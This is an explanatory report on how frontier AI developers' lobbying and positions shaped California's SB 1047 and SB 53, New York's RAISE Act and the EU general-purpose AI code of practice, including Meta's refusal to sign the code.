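# How AI developers' divisions and political spending shaped the frontier AI laws of 2025

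## The laws, the interested parties and California's failed bill of 2024

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies can afford to train them. In 2025 California, New York and the European Union each adopted rules for those companies. The rules largely address catastrophic risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside their developers' control. The companies disagreed in public about what the rules should contain and which government should write them, and some of their investors and executives later spent heavily on elections.

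California's measure is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. They did so in March 2026. The European measure is a code of practice from July 2025 that companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, the union's general law on AI.

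| Measure | Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers, who train models with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
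| RAISE Act, as amended | New York | Large frontier developers, on California's model | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours; answer to a new state oversight office | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | European Union | Providers of general-purpose AI that choose to sign; the safety chapter concerns the most powerful models, by default those above 10^25 operations | Document models and respect copyright; for the most powerful models, assess and limit severe risks and report serious incidents | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act duties behind it apply from 2 August 2025 |

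"Operations" here are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model, a rough stand-in for how powerful the model will be. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch". Under it, a large developer explains whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for departing from that explanation. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *What They Are Saying*, contrasted California, which makes developers publish a less detailed safety plan, with Europe, where signatories give theirs to a regulator in private. Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and the failed bill before it.

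### Why an incremental strategy depends on what can pass

An incremental strategy begins with modest rules, such as disclosure requirements, and builds towards stronger oversight as regulators gain experience. Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, made a version of the case for this strategy in a letter to Newsom in August 2024. It argued that methods for reducing risk were changing too fast for detailed rules, so the state should require a safety process without dictating its contents. It added that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft could make more sense later, perhaps in "as little as 2-3 years".

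The strategy depends on having a first law to build on. A strong bill that the governor vetoes produces no published frameworks, incident reports, experienced officials or statute to amend. Those who follow the strategy therefore have to ask whose support each clause would lose, and whether that person or company can block the bill.

Anthropic's letter also gives the best reason to doubt that a modest first step is enough. If the law required only openness, Anthropic wrote, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It therefore called stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, essential to any framework. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed a year later, left out much of this. It lets the state fine a company that breaks its own promises, but it creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

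### Who takes part

Frontier developers bear the cost of the rules and know the most about the models. The main ones in these disputes are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their investors have somewhat different interests. A venture capital firm typically owns stakes in many startups that build on other companies' models, so it worries about rules that might apply to small firms or discourage developers from giving models away.

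Safety and civil society groups do much of the work of getting a bill written. In California, the "sponsors" of a bill are the outside organisations that propose it and lobby for it. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined them for the 2024 bill, and the Secure AI Project joined them for SB 53. These groups do not speak for all critics of the industry. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute said in a CalMatters article, also carried by KQED, that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk in 2024 and too little on discrimination.

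Legislators write and amend bills, and the governor can sign or veto them. The California legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, but it has not done so in more than four decades. A governor who objects to a bill can therefore block it alone or demand changes in return for signing it. In New York, changes that legislators promise in such a deal are called chapter amendments.

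Federal preemption and super PACs extend the contest beyond the state capitals. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which overrides stronger state laws, or a floor, which sets a national minimum and leaves stronger state laws in place. A company that asks for "one federal standard" may mean either. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Since 2025, rival super PAC networks with money from the AI industry have given legislators another reason to consider who opposes their bills.

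### Support, opposition and silence

A company can take a position on a bill by writing to its author, a committee or the governor. Formal positions in Sacramento include "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended", each of which comes with a list of the changes that would win the company's support or end its opposition. These lists are useful evidence because anyone can later compare them with the final text.

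A company can also lobby through a trade association, which companies pay to represent their industry. Its members share both the cost of lobbying and the blame for it. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to vote against Wiener's bill on behalf of a coalition of associations. It mentioned that "many of our members" had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, but didn't name any of them. A reader can infer that some members opposed the bill, but not which ones, how strongly, or whether others disagreed.

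The record of developers' positions on SB 53 is even sparser. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in September 2025, Anthropic was the only large frontier developer registered as a supporter or opponent. It supported the bill, and the registered opponents were associations.

A company's absence from such lists is equally weak evidence of consent and of hidden opposition. The company may accept the bill, not care about it, be waiting for amendments, or be content to let an association object. It can also lobby a good deal without taking an official position. In 2024, Microsoft told KQED, for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that it had no position on Wiener's bill and would prefer federal legislation. Yet The Markup, in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), counted Microsoft with Meta and Google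 among the companies that had sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also applied to new versions of such models made with more than $10 million of further training.

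Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

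The bill contained several ways to check on compliance:

- From 2026 an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit.
- A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance.
- Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.
- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

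A court could have imposed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the definition of a covered model. SB 53 has no ban on release, no audit requirement and no such board.

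### How the companies lined up in 2024

OpenAI opposed the bill mainly over who should regulate. In a letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. It argued that if states competed with the federal government for scarce specialists, both would be weaker. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. OpenAI saw a role for states on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and it listed bills in Congress that it supported.

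Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to the enforcement role of state agencies but did not contest the tests, the audits or the reporting deadline. Wiener accepted that federal law would be better. He said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*. He and OpenAI disagreed mainly about whether Congress would act. Anthropic agreed with Wiener on this, expecting no federal action "in the necessary window of time".

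Meta and Google also criticized the bill's contents. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to obligations on open-source developers that he considered unrealistic, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter against the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it.

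The most substantial of these objections concerned open source. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can retrain the model. The Chamber of Commerce coalition gave the example of a stranger who retrains an open model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. Wiener's final text partly addressed this objection. It required a shutdown capability only for copies under the developer's control, and it treated anyone who retrained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, as a new developer. The original developer's duty of care still covered cheaper modifications, so a company that published its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them.

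Some of the other objections were weaker. The founders claimed in their letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. They based this on a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, and Wiener dropped the perjury penalty in August. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that the harms were "theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

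### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position on 23 July. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", meaning published safety protocols, honesty about them and an incentive to make them work. It argued that the state should not judge the protocols in advance, but should hold a company liable if a poor protocol contributed to an actual catastrophe. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Anthropic's main requests compare with the final text as follows.

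| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | No division, but the Government Operations Agency took on some of its powers, alongside the new board |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Narrower fines, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Let the quality of a company's protocol count when a court judges its care | In the bill |
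| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | No such rules |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Checks still in the bill |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Deadline still 72 hours |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still in the bill |

On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original". It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain, listed its remaining concerns and stopped short of endorsing the bill. SB 53, enacted a year later, included the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had preferred.

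Accounts differ on whom the cuts were meant to satisfy. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes them as a response to industry advice. Wiener told KQED that he made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a budget deficit, and that he had no interest in "passing a symbolic bill". Both explanations may be true, since a new state division would have cost money and the prospect of one alarmed the companies.

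Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would attract broader support, but there is little sign that it did. OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill six days after the amendments. Two days later, the Chamber of Commerce coalition wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. The Senate, which had first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, approved the weaker version by 30 to 9. The concessions were late and partial, so this is not a clean test of the prediction, but they changed the position of one frontier developer and none of the large associations.

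Prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, set out her opposition in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". But the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Wiener's office publicised their support in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. By the time the bill reached Newsom, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

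### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. An override needs 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Assembly had passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, so supporters had enough votes only in the Senate. The legislature had also long let vetoes stand.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected first that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model. He wrote that any framework should be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

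Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. His complaint about thresholds was much closer to that of the Chamber of Commerce coalition, which had criticized the bill for "equating model size to risk". Supporters of the bill thought he had exaggerated its burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

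### The expert working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise the state on AI guardrails. Li had publicly opposed the bill, which probably made the group's advice harder for other opponents to dismiss. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

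In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information about their safety practices and outsiders would be able to check it, and favoured third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. They drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies, whose internal research had pointed to dangers long before the public learned of them, but said they did not assume that AI companies had the same motives.

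They argued that good policy can rest on modelling, experiment and historical comparison as well as on harm that has already occurred, which bears directly on the complaint that the harms were theoretical. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they argued, to know what it would do. They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

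Two of their other points had mixed implications for an incremental strategy. They argued from the history of the internet that early choices have lasting effects, which is a reason to act early but also to worry about a weak first law. They accepted that thresholds such as training compute are imperfect but necessary, and wanted the state to be able to revise them. They warned against basing thresholds on company size, since a small developer can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

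Wiener presented SB 53 as putting these recommendations into law. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised, and it applied its main duties only to companies with high revenue, the kind of test the working group had advised against. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), praised its "commonsense guardrails". The stronger evidence of risk may have influenced him. But his stated objection to targeting the largest models applied almost as much to SB 53 as to SB 1047, and the biggest difference between the two bills was that SB 53 required less of developers.

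## The EU code of practice and Meta's refusal to sign

The European Union already had a binding law when it asked companies to sign the code of practice. The AI Act of 2024 applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and the code describes one way to comply. A company that declines to sign loses a convenient way to show compliance but must still meet the Act's requirements. Meta's refusal therefore had much less effect than the opposition to SB 1047, which helped decide whether California would have a law at all.

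### How the code works with the AI Act

The Act states its duties in general terms. Under Article 53, a provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

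The code turns these duties into 40 measures, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

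The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code in a "gap analysis". The Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will know less about how they comply. A company may leave out a chapter when it signs, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that part of the Act. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time.

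### What the safety chapter requires

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much of each risk to accept and agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. The signatory sets the limits itself, unlike under SB 1047's ban on release, but must justify them to the regulator.

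Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

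- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The public learns less than the regulator because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

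### What changed between the drafts

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, which began in July 2024. The process had more than 1,400 participants, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

The politics of AI in Brussels changed while the experts worked. The Commission that took office after the Act's adoption wanted Europe to lead in AI and promised to cut red tape, most explicitly in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, this created tension because the experts had to turn general legal duties into detailed technical rules while the Commission was trying to simplify its rules.

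In January 2025, eight digital lobby groups told the European Commission that the code would add requirements the AI Act did not contain. Joel Kaplan, who became Meta's chief global affairs officer that month, soon called the draft "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, dropped the key performance indicators that would have let regulators measure whether companies were keeping their commitments. The experts wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Twelve European digital associations objected to the reporting, and their April letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative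 burden* reported that they considered the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step. In May, *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), from a broader group of associations, quoted the Commission's own action plan to support a simpler code.

The final code had ten commitments for models with systemic risk, down from 16 in the third draft. The substance changed less than the count, because the experts merged some commitments and kept the main duties on outside testing, security and incident reports. The loss of the performance indicators was probably more important, since it left the AI Office with fewer fixed measures for judging a company. The changes followed lobbyists' complaints, but it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because the Commission also had its own reasons for wanting simpler rules.

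Copyright holders did worse. They had wanted strict technical rules on the use of protected works in training, while the developers wanted more freedom. In its *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* (2025), News Media Europe complained that the copyright chapter had "gone from bad to worse" in the third draft. It suspected that the drafters were weakening copyright because they believed this would make Europe more competitive. The final chapter commits signatories to obey robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell automated visitors what they may copy. Many rights holders consider robots.txt inadequate, but they had not agreed on a replacement, which weakened their position against companies with a common aim.

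A separate campaign sought to delay the Act itself by two years. The European companies asking for the delay included the French developer Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, and the chip equipment maker ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus, according to The Brussels Times's *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. The Commission replied in July 2025 that it would not pause any of the Act's legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss when companies would have to implement the code and suggested the end of the year. It also said that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet implemented all of it as acting in good faith.

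### Kaplan's reasons and the text

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the experts delivered the final code, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. He said the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not say which measures he meant. He added that he shared European businesses' fears that such "over-reach" would hold back frontier AI in Europe.

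The complaint about uncertainty had some basis. The Commission published its guidelines on which models and companies the rules covered on the same day as Kaplan's statement, and it did not formally approve the code until 1 August. The safety chapter also expects signatories in many cases "to adopt at least the state of the art", a standard that will change as the science does. But Article 55 itself requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so Meta faces that uncertainty whether or not it signs. Lawyers at William Fry also thought the code left important questions open, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. As the title suggests, a company that refuses to sign may face more uncertainty, because it has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

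Not signing leaves Meta freer to argue that the Act requires less than the code does, which a company might reasonably want if it expected to disagree with the regulator. Kaplan did not give this reason, but it would explain why a company worried about legal uncertainty would turn down the code, the easier way to reduce it.

To the second complaint, the Commission answers that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies to meet existing ones. That is formally correct, but some measures are more specific than anything in the Act's articles. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but not to use outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions independent testing only as one option. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, while the code also commits signatories to try to prevent their models from producing infringing copies and to deal with complaints from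 rights holders.

"Far beyond" is still an exaggeration, at least for the safety chapter. The Act called for a code setting out how to assess and manage systemic risks, and most of the commitments are recognisable ways of carrying out the duties in Article 55. Meta refused to sign any part of the code even after the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out.

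Kaplan had earlier complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". His complaint continued Meta's argument against SB 1047 and was aimed mainly at the Act. The Act exempts open-source models from part of Article 53 but withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta has since become less committed to open models. It kept the weights of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026, and when it released version 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights.

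### Who signed, and why

The Commission's own list of signatories, as it stood in September 2026, shows how isolated Meta was among the large Western developers.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta; also the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

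xAI, Elon Musk's company, has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice is some evidence against the idea that the safety chapter was unworkable for an American frontier developer. Meta was the only large one to reject it.

Several signatories had criticized the Act or the code. Mistral had asked for a two-year delay, but it had already said it would sign when Meta announced its refusal. A delay would have postponed Mistral's duties, but once the Commission refused, the company had to meet them from 2 August, and following the code was probably the cheapest way to do so.

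Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign, although it remained concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It added that the final version of the code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first. OpenAI presented the code as a workable way to meet EU rules while it expanded in the region. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected the company to sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

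Companies make such statements with regulators in mind, so their incentives are probably better evidence of their motives. Signatories got more predictable inspections, a lenient first year, and a place on the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that works out how to apply the code consistently. They could also withdraw later.

OpenAI, which had signed the code, also proposed in August 2025 that California treat signatories as complying with state rules. A year later, shortly before EU enforcement began, it described its safety practices in terms of the code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

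Amazon and Google signed the code despite their trade association's criticism of it. CCIA Europe, whose members also include Meta, said the day after publication that the code still imposed a "disproportionate" burden, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

### What the refusal has cost Meta

Meta's refusal to sign had few visible consequences in the first year. A Commission spokesperson warned that companies complying by other means risked "increased regulatory scrutiny". But the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Act also gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, including Meta's Llama models from that period.

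According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta took in $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). At that rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be nearly $6.8 billion. Signatories face the same maximum as Meta, because the fines are for breaking the Act, not for declining to sign the code.

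The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the office expected recipients to have already signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If he is right, the code has become the practical standard even for companies that rejected it. That would give Kaplan's complaint more weight than it had in July 2025, because the Commission had defended the code's detail partly by saying the code was voluntary.

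It is unclear whether Meta received one of these requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received one, but did not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had written to them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

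Signing has not spared other companies from scrutiny. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents involving their models, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. So far, the regulator seems to care at least as much about what a company's models have done as about whether the company signed.

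The AI Office may also struggle to give non-signatories the additional scrutiny it promised. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. Draft procedural rules from October 2026 would give the office more time to impose fines by restarting the five-year period after any of six kinds of investigative step, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). In November, Pour Demain and other groups were still urging EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed its requests with model evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

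Meta has kept its access to the EU market, whatever additional supervision it faces, and still chooses which codes to accept. In July 2026 it signed a different code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, which supports Article 50 of the Act. Reinisch (2026) stated Meta's support for labelling in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, but warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers". More than 180 organisations had signed that code by the end of the month, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). On 7 December, Meta announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that its Muse personal agent was available in the EU.

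### What a refusal can block

Meta's refusal could not suspend the Act's duties and did not stop the Commission from approving the code. The Commission could also adopt an implementing act giving the code "general validity" across the EU. Companies could not veto such an act, although a qualified majority of member states could reject it.

A refusal can still make the law harder to enforce. The AI Office has to assess Meta's measures individually, which is more work for its small staff, and Meta can defend a narrower reading of the Act if the two disagree. The effect would be greater if more companies refused. Marcelin and Apraxine called the signatures of all major providers "an important step in implementing the AI Act", and a code that most of them had rejected would have been a weak benchmark. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore had some bargaining power before publication, when the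 experts still needed a text that large developers would accept. By the time Meta announced its decision, the text was final and several competitors had said they would, or probably would, sign.

The companies that wanted a delay later got one through amendments to the Act. The Commission proposed these amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also moved the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delay helped manufacturers such as Airbus more than it helped Meta, because the duties on general-purpose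 models and the powers to enforce them stayed on schedule. A company that wants to weaken the duties on its models would have to persuade the Commission, the Parliament and the member states, all of which were needed to move the other dates.

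## California's SB 53: the cuts, the opposition and Anthropic's endorsement

Unlike the EU, California had no frontier AI law when Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Wiener began with a much smaller bill, expanded it in July, and dropped a large part of the expansion in the two weeks before the final votes. Most of the dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

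| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | The Senate passes a bill on whistleblowers and public computing | 37–0 |
| 8 July | Wiener adds safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports | |
| 16 July | The Assembly's privacy committee approves the bill and adds audits | 10–0 |
| 29 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill without the audits; the new text appears on 2 September | 11–1 |
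| 5 September | The Assembly amends the bill again on the floor | |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill | |
| 11 September | The privacy committee approves the narrower bill | 12–1 |
| 12 September | The Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| 13 September | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it | |

### From whistleblowers to safety frameworks

The bill that senators passed in May protected people at AI companies who warned of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It did not require safety frameworks, reports on new models or incident reports. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) noted that the committee had received no timely opposition.

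Eight senators voted against the final version of SB 53. Only three senators had not voted when the earlier bill passed 37–0 in May, so at least five of the eight had voted for it. The May vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed.

Wiener expanded the bill after the governor's working group published its final report in June. The US Senate had just dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from its budget bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The new text added the duties that the state Senate's version had lacked. The bill's sponsor Encode AI, also known as Encode Justice, said the changes would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and "level the playing field".

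The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill. Its analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the amendments that Wiener accepted. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether a large developer was following its own framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. The committee compared a company that checks itself to a student who grades their own exam. It chose 2030 because few firms could yet do such audits.

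The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Other amendments added a scale of fines and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, which the final law kept.

### What legislators cut

The cuts came in two rounds. The first, on 29 August, removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported these changes before the second round. The floor amendments of 5 September then narrowed the whistleblower protections, among other things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its 11 September analysis that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose concerns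 led to which cut. The table compares the July version with the final law and with what opponents had requested in public.

| Provision | July version | Final law | Public requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None in the trade associations' published letters |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million; smaller frontier developers publish a short report | OpenAI wanted relief for smaller developers; associations opposed size tests |
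| Maximum fine | $10 million, for the worst repeat violations | $1 million | Associations wanted milder enforcement but named no figure |
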